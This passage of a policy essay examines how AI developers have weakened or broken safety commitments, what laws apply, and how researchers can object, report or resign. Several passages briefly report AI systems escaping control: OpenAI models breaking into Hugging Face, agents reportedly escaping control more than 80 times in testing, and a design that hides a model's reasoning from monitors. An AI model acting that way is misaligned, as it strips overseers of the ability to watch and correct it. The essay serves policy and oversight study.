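Anthropic can fairly reply that its pledge was never absolute. The policy had always allowed changes, and its first version had an exception for an extreme emergency. Under the second version, from October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, but it would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government for regulation. Employees who described the pledge as binding seldom seem to have stressed the exception.

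Changed circumstances are a weak excuse for dropping the promise. Competition was easy to foresee in 2023. Anthropic had promised to pause if its safeguards were not ready, so the difficulty of building them is hardly a reason not to pause. A rival's breach had not released the company either. In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses and others race ahead, "has not yet arisen".

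A better defence is that keeping the promise would eventually have made the public less safe. If that is true, Anthropic was right to change it. But the argument depends on the company's own judgement that the world is better off with Anthropic at the front of AI development, a judgement that also suits its investors.

The new policy does make some promises about competitors, mostly concerning "highly capable" models, which could replace Anthropic's entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and a clear lead, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model can make that case, Anthropic will match their safeguards or delay until it can. It also promises to make a significant effort to match any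 competitor's better safeguard that it could adopt at similar cost, but it does not promise to delay a release to do so.

Williams and Freund observed that this reverses the starting point. The old policy began with strong safeguards that Anthropic could weaken if others did not keep up, while the new one begins with weaker commitments that Anthropic strengthens if others do. In the repeated game, if every laboratory waits for proof of the others' restraint, none of them starts to show any. Anthropic intends to publish evidence of its own safeguards, which could help, but another company would still have to believe it and respond.

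Anthropic had also made a similar promise with 15 other companies at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. They committed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. Rewriting its own policy did not release Anthropic from that joint commitment.

Since February Anthropic has shown restraint that its new policy did not clearly require. It held back Mythos until June, then delayed training in November. Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if the company ever made an important sacrifice by pausing for an extended period. A delay of about two months, with other research continuing, may not meet that test, but it is more than he seemed to expect. Anthropic can still reverse the decision whenever it likes, whereas a pledge would have made doing so embarrassing.

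### OpenAI's clause on rivals

In an April 2025 post about its revised Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and assess whether the adjustment would meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

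A condition announced in advance is fairer than an unconditional promise that a company later withdraws, because nobody who reads it can claim to have expected more. A rival's carelessness does not cancel the duty to the public, and the requirement to assess the overall risk reflects this. OpenAI also had a plausible reason for the clause, since strict limits do less good once attackers can get an equivalent system elsewhere.

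Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and quoted a statement from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute. The clause could let one careless company lower standards everywhere. If each developer agrees only to stay slightly safer than the least careful one, all the others may weaken their safeguards when that company does. Each step might look too small to "meaningfully" increase the risk, but ten steps that each raised it by 5% would together raise it by 63%.

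OpenAI would also decide for itself whether the clause's conditions were met. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its leaders can approve or reject recommendations about safeguards, and a board committee oversees them. Those leaders would lose sales if they kept strict safeguards while a competitor did not. The clause would be much more convincing if an outside evaluator had to confirm that the rival's system was dangerous and that weaker safeguards would do no extra harm.

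### Microsoft's test in India

Microsoft's reported test of GPT-4 in India is closer to an ordinary breach, because Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed that their joint Deployment Safety Board would review such models before release. Microsoft wrote that the companies had established the board's processes in 2021.

In April 2026 the New Yorker journalists Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported that Microsoft had quietly tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022. They wrote that Microsoft did so without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice, according to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. Their investigation drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. Windows Central reported that OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations.

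A former OpenAI employee had described the tests to the New York Times in June 2024. Microsoft first denied they had involved GPT-4, then said some small tests had used an early version of the model and the board had not reviewed them beforehand. The board was supposed to find out what a model could do before the public used it. Although Microsoft might argue that a small test is not a release, testing a model on people who don't know they are taking part exposes them to the same dangers as a release would.

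It is unclear whether the companies' contract required the procedure, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI could have sued. Suing would have been unattractive anyway, because OpenAI depended on Microsoft for money and computing power. But the board existed to protect the public, and OpenAI had no right to excuse the lack of review on the public's behalf. Once OpenAI's managers knew about the test, they owed it to the users in India to ask Microsoft to pause the test until the board had examined the model, and to make sure those users learned what had happened.

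### How well companies have kept voluntary commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) is a more systematic guide than individual scandals to how often companies break their word. It scored 16 companies on the commitments they had made to the White House, most of them in 2023, by comparing each company's public disclosures with a detailed list of criteria. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The six highest scorers, each with at least 60%, were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

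Companies did worst on their commitment to protect model weights from theft. The average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The study measured what companies could show the public, so those 11 may have had good security but disclosed nothing about it, and a high score may partly reflect a willingness to publish.

It also found that many of the commitments were too vague to say exactly what would satisfy them, and that nobody had set up a way to monitor them. More than two years after the first companies signed, outsiders still could not tell from public information how far the companies had complied.

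The Seoul commitments were easier to check in one respect, because the companies had to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. Four more companies later joined the original 16. Williams and Freund counted 12 companies with such frameworks in early 2026, so at least eight of the 20 signatories had apparently still not published one a year after the deadline.

In 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, assessed 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%.

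Their scores measure what companies wrote and are little evidence of whether the companies followed it. A company that ignored an excellent framework could outscore one that fully followed a modest framework. The White House study has a similar limitation because it relied on what companies disclosed. Finding out whether a company delayed a launch when its framework required it would take access to internal records, which is why broken commitments so often become public through leaks.

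### When a broken promise has legal effect

A company can abandon many safety promises without any legal consequence. Several laws now cover some of them:

| Law | What it can reach | Who can enforce it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Failure to follow a published safety framework, and misleading statements about catastrophic risk | State Attorney General | Up to $1 million per violation |
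| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Similar failures | State Attorney General | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | Failure to assess and reduce severe risks from the most capable models | European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| American consumer law | Claims likely to mislead consumers about something that matters to them | Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general | Court orders, refunds and sometimes fines |
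| American securities law | Misleading statements that matter to investors | Securities and Exchange Commission and investors | Fines and damages |

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation under SB 53 in February 2026, within weeks of the law taking effect. It alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework required (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had treated the model as "High" risk for cybersecurity, and the group argued that the framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging work.

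OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It said that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods, which it did not believe this one could do. OpenAI may have intended that meaning, but if a company can settle an ambiguity in its own favour after launch, its promise does little to constrain it. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, and there are good reasons to treat safety frameworks the same way. Only the Attorney General can sue over an alleged violation, so the Midas Project could not test its argument in court.

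A company can also choose which of its promises the law covers. To meet its legal obligations, Anthropic publishes a Frontier Compliance Framework that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, criticised the compliance document as weaker and said it contained nothing binding on internal use. In a reply reproduced on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, Amodei defended both the separate document and the revised policy. Mowshowitz summarised the defence as a need for flexibility. Because the pause pledge was in the voluntary policy, removing it probably did not violate SB 53, though the law's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies wherever a company makes them.

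SB 53 also has gaps. OpenAI, which once opposed the law, asked California in August to extend it to models still in training, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face in July without triggering any disclosure rule.

In Europe, companies can sign a Code of Practice to show that they are meeting the AI Act's requirements. Signing is voluntary, but a company that leaves the Code must still show by other means that it complies with the Act. Anthropic and OpenAI both signed in 2025. The Code's safety chapter lets signatories proceed with a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. In Europe, then, Anthropic still has something close to its old pledge. It sets its own criteria for "acceptable", but the Commission can question them and, since August 2026, can fine a company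 that breaks the Act.

American consumer law is broader and less predictable. A claim can be deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that would affect her choices. A company that advertises a safeguard it doesn't have is clearly at risk. One that sincerely promised to pause and later changed its mind is safer, unless it kept advertising the promise after deciding to drop it. On 1 June 2026 Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and Altman, alleging that they had launched ChatGPT using deceptive practices and disregarded safety warnings, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). The suit relies partly on the state's law on deceptive and unfair trade practices, which shows how a state with no AI safety statute could still test a company's claims.

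Developers separately owe investors the truth. A company selling shares can't describe a safeguard as working if its managers know it has failed, or present a danger as merely possible when it has already occurred. But these rules compensate investors for losses, so if a company drops a costly safety promise and its share price rises, investors may have no claim, however much risk the public bears.

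Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are public benefit corporations, which Delaware law requires to balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that balance, so the public cannot, even though it is supposed to benefit. In a listed company, those shareholders need at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

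### The promise at issue in *Musk v. OpenAI*

Elon Musk's lawsuit was the best-known attempt to hold OpenAI to a founding promise. Musk, who co-founded and helped fund the organisation as a non-profit, sued in 2024. He claimed that its leaders had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves by turning it into a profit-making business.

After a three-week trial in Oakland, the nine jurors took less than two hours on 18 May 2026 to decide that Musk had sued too late. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reported that they stopped at the first question on their form. Their verdict was only advisory, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims as untimely. Fortune (2026) reported that Musk's lawyer reserved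 the right to appeal and that the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult.

The verdict concerned "timing, not purpose", as University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* put it, so nobody has decided whether OpenAI broke its promise. The jurors also did not rule on the claim that Microsoft had helped it do so, or on OpenAI's defence that Musk had himself behaved badly by trying to hire its staff for a rival business.

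A company that moves away from a promise in small steps benefits from such time limits, because each step may seem too minor to justify a lawsuit and the deadline may pass before the whole change is obvious. People who rely on a promise should object at the first clear departure and keep a record of it. State attorneys general, who oversee charities for the public, can also act earlier. In California and Delaware, they obtained safety and governance conditions before letting OpenAI complete its restructuring in October 2025.

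### Leaving a commitment

Even a developer with good reasons to abandon a commitment has obligations to the people who relied on it. It should tell them early enough that they can protect themselves or object before the change takes effect. Anthropic's policy requires the company to publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect, which may leave outsiders no time to do either. SB 53 is even more lenient, because it lets developers publish a change up to 30 days after making it.

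Late changes to a commitment also invite suspicion. In May 2025, the same month Anthropic first activated its stricter security standard, it narrowed the standard to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders. The company argued that the dangers did not warrant that protection, and it may have been right. But people could reasonably wonder whether it had weakened the standard because it would soon have to meet it. Outside an emergency, 60 days' notice would be reasonable for any change that weakens a safeguard, though changes that strengthen one can take effect immediately.

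The developer also owes reasons that others can test. Anthropic did this fairly well in February, when it admitted that parts of its original plan had failed and explained which. It could also have stated what evidence would lead it to restore the pledge. A reason such as "competition has increased" is too vague to check. A useful explanation would identify the competing systems, describe what they can do and estimate how much extra harm the developer's own change would cause.

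Before changing a commitment, a developer should consult the people it protected. Anthropic's board approves changes to its policy in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company set up to represent its public mission. That is better than leaving the decision to managers, but neither the board nor the trust can speak for the hospitals or governments that planned around the old policy. Consultation can be quick if the developer asks for objections to a specific draft.

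To repair a broken agreement, a developer must replace as much of the lost protection as possible. Anthropic now promises to publish reports on the risks of its models every three to six months, including some models that only its staff use. These reports give outsiders more information, but they can't stop a dangerous release as a pause would. Williams and Freund suggested that the company could also commit to a minimum level of staffing or spending on its safety goals, or require its board to approve the release of very capable models. Either would burden the company much less than an open-ended pause.

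Suppose the nine-person firm has publicly promised not to release its model's weights for a year, and after five months an open-weight model appears that seems equivalent. The founders should test that model themselves and ask an outside evaluator to confirm the comparison. If they still want to release their own, they should give pump manufacturers and hospitals 60 days' notice, ask which flaws remain unrepaired, and use those 60 days to help repair them with the model. If a manufacturer then shows that the firm's model can exploit a pump that the other model can't, the founders should keep their promise, because the original reason for it still applies.

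## What individual researchers may do when their employer breaks its commitments

Companies often break safety promises where only their own staff can see it, for example in a testing log or a meeting about a launch date. Suppose a company promises in its published safety framework that an outside evaluator will test every new model for ten days before launch. A researcher on the safety team finds that the evaluator had the latest model for only four days and that managers plan to announce that the company followed its framework. She can't stop the launch, but she knows the company is about to mislead people who relied on its promise.

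A researcher whose employer breaks its commitments could respond with anything from a private objection to a public accusation. The more drastic responses need a more serious breach and better evidence, because they do more harm to her and other people. She doesn't have to try every milder response first. If people are in immediate danger, or the person she would normally tell is responsible for the breach, she can go straight to someone who can act.

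### Objecting, refusing and going to the board

An honest concern and a reason for it are enough for the researcher to object internally. She may be mistaken, since the evaluator might have agreed to a shorter test, but a colleague could quickly clear that up. She should quote the promise, state what she found, and ask in writing for an answer while there is still time to change the launch. She may lose some goodwill by objecting, but it places very little burden on the company.

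Managers can ignore a researcher's objection. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter that twenty House Democrats sent to OpenAI in October. Citing the New York Times, they wrote that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. The warnings didn't prevent the break-in, but they make it harder for the company to argue that nobody saw the danger.

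If her managers won't listen, the researcher can refuse any task that would make her part of the breach, such as signing a statement that the testing was complete. She needs to be sure what the statement is for, but she doesn't need to prove that the model is dangerous. She may lose a promotion or her job, and a colleague may come under pressure to sign instead. She should keep doing work that protects people, such as monitoring the model, because refusing that would harm the public for her managers' decision.

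A researcher can go to the board once managers have had a fair chance to respond, or immediately if they are hiding the breach from the directors. Directors can overrule managers, and because they are already entitled to know the company's secrets, she breaks no confidence by telling them. She should bring a short timeline with the promise, the dates of the test and the managers' replies.

Going to the board can still be risky. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher whom OpenAI fired in April 2024, says the company used a pretext to punish him for taking security concerns to its board, according to thezvi. OpenAI accused him of leaking. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that he said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

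An anonymous channel reduces this risk. California's SB 53 requires large developers to provide one for employees who work on catastrophic risks. The company must send monthly updates to anyone who files a report and share the reports with its officers and directors at least every quarter. But if only three people could have seen the testing log, managers may easily guess who filed the report.

### Reporting to an authority

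The researcher should consider going to a regulator or an attorney general if the company has probably broken the law or put outsiders in serious danger, and the people inside who could fix it haven't done so. An authority can demand records and keep them confidential, but it needs specific details, such as who made a decision, when, and which documents record it. She should see a lawyer before copying anything. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people from liability for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or a government official, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law, but it doesn't guarantee that they will keep their jobs.

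Researchers can sometimes appeal to an authority without revealing company secrets. In April 2025, a group that included former OpenAI employees asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to halt the company's restructuring. NBC Los Angeles' *Ex-OpenAI staffers urge states not to approve ChatGPT maker's restructuring effort* quoted one of them, Jacob Hilton, who said OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly told staff that its main duty was to humanity and that this promise was legally binding. The group could make its case from the company's charter and founding documents. The following month, OpenAI said that its non-profit parent would keep control, and the two attorneys general later obtained further conditions. Others, including Musk, were also pressing OpenAI, so these results can't be attributed to the letter alone.

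In other cases, investigators struggle without help from inside the company. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of every incident, and that it answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. OpenAI said in the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that it had engaged constructively with the Attorney General and would continue to. No court has yet ruled on the allegations. If they are true, an employee who could tell investigators which records to ask for would help them a great deal.

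An unfounded report can also do harm. Safety staff may have to stop their work to answer lawyers, and innocent colleagues may spend months under suspicion. The researcher should therefore separate what she saw from what she suspects.

### Resigning

Resignation makes sense when a researcher can't stay without taking part in the wrongdoing, or when the company is using her reputation to reassure people. She doesn't need proof that would satisfy a court, because she is only deciding where to work. But people outside the company won't know why she left unless she tells them.

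Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team on controlling very advanced AI, publicly explained his resignation in May 2024. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing power, but he said the team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight recent departures of people known for their concerns about safety, including two whom OpenAI had reportedly fired over alleged leaks. OpenAI then closed the team. Leike had told the public about a possible broken promise without revealing how any model worked, but OpenAI lost people who might have objected if it broke a promise later.

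Jacob Coxon's resignation drew far more attention. He worked on pretraining at OpenAI from 2023 until July 2026 and then at Anthropic. On 8 September he resigned and wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026).

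Coxon objected to the race as a whole rather than to a particular broken commitment. The Greek site Insider.gr reported in *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* that he thought Anthropic's efforts were sincere, but that no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses humans without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. Because he revealed no technical secrets, his posts contained nothing rivals or criminals could use, but outsiders could also check little of what he wrote and had to decide how far to trust his judgement.

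Some of Coxon's colleagues supported him without leaving. Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 10%, though he considered the risk from current models relatively low. Another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, said such concern tends to increase with seniority, according to International Business Times Australia's *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*. A researcher whose employer tolerates this kind of candour can warn the public and still influence the work.

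William Saunders, who resigned from the Superalignment team in February 2024, thought about how people in this position could avoid fooling themselves. His *Principles for the AGI Race*, published that August, draws on the history of the atomic bomb, including the example of Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left the Manhattan Project when it became clear that Germany would not build a bomb.

Saunders's principles apply to anyone helping to build a dangerous technology. People making high-risk decisions should seek the broadest and most legitimate authority they can, and should not impose serious risks on others without overwhelming evidence that the benefits outweigh them. If they are racing a rival, they should keep checking how close the rival is, weigh the harm of losing against the dangers of racing, seriously try the alternatives, and have a way to leave the race. They should not give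 power to unaccountable people or institutions, and they should notice when they can no longer live up to their own principles.

These principles don't tell an employee exactly when to resign. When she takes the job, she could write down which broken promises would make her leave. Otherwise she may accept each small breach because it seems only slightly worse than the last. Saunders's test of "overwhelming evidence" is also hard to apply when delay is itself dangerous, for instance if defenders urgently need a system to repair hospital equipment.

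### Telling the public

Going public is justified when the breach matters to people outside the company, publicity could help them or force a correction, and the quieter options have failed or would take too long. The researcher in the example could announce that the evaluator had four days instead of ten. She should have documents that prove it, because the company can publicly deny her claim. She may face a lawsuit and find it hard to get another job. Her colleagues may also lose access to information if managers respond by trusting fewer people.

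Researchers who speak anonymously risk less personally, as did the employees behind Axios's November report on models that companies were struggling to control. But readers then can't judge how well placed a source was to know the facts or what she might gain by speaking.

Employees can also speak out together. In July 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier". The statement argued that industry, government and society might need the option of buying time to deal with emerging risks, build safeguards and strengthen oversight, and warned that competition made it hard for any company to slow down alone. Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, said she was one of 1,386 signatories and guessed that they made up 8–10% of the staff at frontier laboratories.

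A collective letter makes it harder for managers to single anyone out, and the number of signatures shows that the concern is shared. This letter was especially safe to sign because its signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. A statement that asks for an option to slow down can build support for a law. But managers would hardly have signed an accusation against themselves, so a researcher who discovers a particular broken promise will usually have to report it separately.

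### Which secrets should stay secret

An employee's promise of confidentiality protects customers' data as well as her employer's profits, and safety teams can study dangerous models only if their colleagues trust them with the results. These are strong reasons to keep ordinary business secrets, but they do little to justify hiding a broken commitment from the people it endangers, because those people never agreed to the secrecy.

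The researcher can often warn people without revealing anything dangerous. The public can act on the news that a company cut its tests short, but doesn't need the prompts that made the model produce instructions for a weapon. The scientists who found that drug-discovery software could design poisons withheld the details when they gave their warning.

Model weights should stay secret even if the company has behaved badly, because nobody could undo a leak. The same goes for details that would enable misuse, such as working attack code or the design of a toxic agent.

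The unilateralist's curse is severe inside a large company. Suppose 300 employees could copy a model's weights, and each has a 1% chance of wrongly concluding that a leak would help the world. If their errors are independent, there is a 95% chance that at least one will leak the weights. A mistaken accusation can also hurt people, but the company can publish evidence to correct it.

Model architectures, the internal designs of models, are a harder case. They are among an AI company's most valuable secrets, and Anthropic keeps them even from METR's embedded staff. But some designs may hide a model's reasoning from the people monitoring it. An employee could warn that her company was considering such a design without explaining how to build it, although competitors might still learn from the warning which idea was worth trying. She should first take the warning to an authority or an evaluator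 that can keep the secret, and go public only if a general description would be enough.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the letter of 2024

In 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million.

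OpenAI backed down within days of press coverage in May 2024. It told former employees that it had not cancelled and would not cancel anyone's vested equity, and it released them from the non-disparagement terms unless the promise was mutual. A company can reasonably pay people to keep trade secrets, but making them choose between their earnings and criticizing the company at all is much harder to justify. It silences the people with the best evidence and harms a public that has no part in the deal.

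That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The signatories included Kokotajlo, Saunders and four current OpenAI employees who stayed anonymous. NBC Washington's *Current and former OpenAI employees warn of AI's ‘serious risks'* reported the letter's argument that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated.

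They asked companies to make four commitments:

- to stop making or enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks
- to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- to support open criticism, as long as staff protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against employees who go public after other processes have failed

The signatories accepted that people should avoid revealing confidential information unnecessarily and should first use an adequate anonymous process if one existed. OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was crucial and that it would keep engaging with governments and civil society.

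Companies have since met some of these demands. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns. In October 2024 Anthropic stated in its Responsible Scaling Policy that its non-disparagement clauses would not stop anyone from raising safety concerns or revealing that such a clause existed. SB 53 later required large developers in California to have an anonymous internal reporting channel. The fourth demand remains the most contested, because companies and employees can disagree about whether a dismissal is retaliation.

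### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026. The fullest account of the dispute is a Wall Street Journal article, which Hindustan Times carried as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Korbak and Balesni had led an influential paper arguing that people should preserve their ability to read a model's written reasoning. That summer, Balesni helped write a proposal for companies to avoid designs that would hide this reasoning.

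Balesni says he discussed the proposal with a board member and a senior executive. He also shared a version without company secrets with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, after OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt. Korbak had a different reason to be in touch with Greenblatt, whom METR had hired to help with its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for that investigation.

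On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but showed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had exchanged disappearing messages with Greenblatt on the app Signal. A week later the company fired them.

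The researchers say OpenAI fired them on a pretext. Korbak said the company told him verbally that it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) quoted his reply that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests, according to the Associated Press (2026). Wang said the company told her it was firing her for accessing an executive's email. She said OpenAI had ignored her request to remove that access, and that she had opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. All three deny sharing confidential information with outsiders, and Greenblatt denies giving any to The Information.

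OpenAI says it found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers described in their public letter, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It told NPR that they had violated its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). It also said safety concerns played no part in the firings. A spokeswoman said OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason the researchers were fired. She added that the company had no problem with Wang's access to the email account itself.

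The public still doesn't know what information OpenAI thinks the researchers mishandled, who received it, or what the further breach of trust was. It also doesn't know who told The Information about Astra. The House Democrats asked OpenAI to explain by 13 November what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal.

Some evidence supports each account. The researchers had criticised OpenAI openly before the leak inquiry and kept their jobs, so it is less likely that criticism alone led to the dismissals. Korbak, for example, had posted that he was "very happy" to be allowed to say how unhappy he was with much of what the company did. OpenAI also had reason to worry about secrecy, since police had recently arrested a man accused of bugging one of its meeting rooms. But the reasons the researchers say they heard mostly concerned contacts that OpenAI had approved or assigned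 to them, and they say they never received a written explanation.

OpenAI may have good legal reasons not to publish the details. But it could give each researcher a written statement of what they did wrong, and let someone independent examine the evidence in confidence. Without that, its remaining staff can't tell which contacts are safe. Korbak said that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise concerns. If so, even evaluators who work in OpenAI's offices will learn less.

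The three asked OpenAI in their letter to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, thezvi reported. Until a company does this, a researcher should get written permission for each outside contact and use a company-approved channel. Disappearing messages protect a conversation from thieves, and Korbak called them basic security practice in Silicon Valley, but they also destroy the record that could show she kept her employer's secrets.

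Coxon avoided this dispute by resigning first and speaking in general terms. The three researchers were trying to change particular decisions from inside, which required closer contact with evaluators and secret information. Their work was probably more useful for catching a specific danger, but it also gave OpenAI more opportunities to accuse them of breaking its rules.

### What whistleblower law protects in December 2026

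No jurisdiction gives AI employees a general right to warn the public. What they may report, and to whom, depends heavily on where they work:

| | California's SB 53 | EU whistleblower directive | US federal law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address critical safety risks | Most workers, including contractors and former staff | Varies by statute; no law specific to AI companies |
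| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | Breaches of certain EU laws, including the AI Act since August 2026 | Particular violations, such as securities fraud |
| Whom they can tell | The Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, and colleagues able to investigate | The employer or an authority, and the public in some cases | Usually a federal agency, Congress or a supervisor |

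SB 53 would help the researcher in the example because the company broke its published framework, which the law required it to follow. She could tell the Attorney General about the shortened test without proving that the model was dangerous. If the company then fired her, she would have to show that her report contributed to the decision. If she did, the company would lose unless it could show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate reasons.

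SB 53 is less useful to someone in Korbak's position. It may protect warnings he gave to managers, if they concerned a danger specific enough to qualify, but it does not list METR or Redwood Research as recipients. It may not help an engineer at a small firm, because it covers only developers of models above its computing threshold. California's general whistleblower law covers more workplaces and also protects people who refuse to take part in illegal activity. But it mainly covers reports of violations of the law, so it may not protect a warning about a danger that breaks no law.

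The EU directive gives more protection for public disclosure. It protects a worker who goes public after reporting a breach to an authority that took no appropriate action, normally within three months. She can go public at once if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may present an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. If her employer punishes her after a protected report, it must prove that it acted for another reason. The main gap is again that she must reasonably believe a law has been broken. An abandoned promise that the AI Act doesn't cover would not be enough, even if many people had relied on it.

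Federal law leaves the largest gaps. It protects employees of listed companies, which now include Anthropic, when they report suspected securities fraud to a federal agency, Congress or a supervisor. This could cover reports of a false safety claim that misled investors. Securities rules also forbid companies, listed or not, to stop staff from contacting the Securities and Exchange Commission about a possible violation. Neither rule covers a danger to the public that involves no fraud.

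The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover some of these cases by protecting current and former employees and contractors who report security vulnerabilities, violations of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it first. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the Democrats who will control the next Congress seem eager to act on AI, but it is unclear what they will do.

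In June two House members, a Republican and a Democrat, released another proposal, a draft Great American AI Act. Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* reported that it would protect whistleblowers but override state rules on AI development for three years. Depending on the final wording, employees in California could gain a federal right but lose their rights under SB 53.

Even a good law can't settle what an employer's motive was. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said it fired her for discriminating against a male employee, not for her objections, and she denied the accusation. Sayidali and her co-authors pointed out that almost nobody in such a position can prove retaliation. The best evidence is usually a dated record of what the employee reported, to whom, and how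 they responded, and the employee has to start it before the dispute begins.

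## Whether codes, oaths or licences would change conduct

Whistleblower law helps a researcher after she has objected. Codes, oaths and licences might make her more likely to object, or make it harder for her employer to find a colleague who won't object. The evidence on codes is thin and mostly discouraging. Supporters of oaths and licences argue largely by analogy with medicine and civil engineering.

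### What developers did after reading a code

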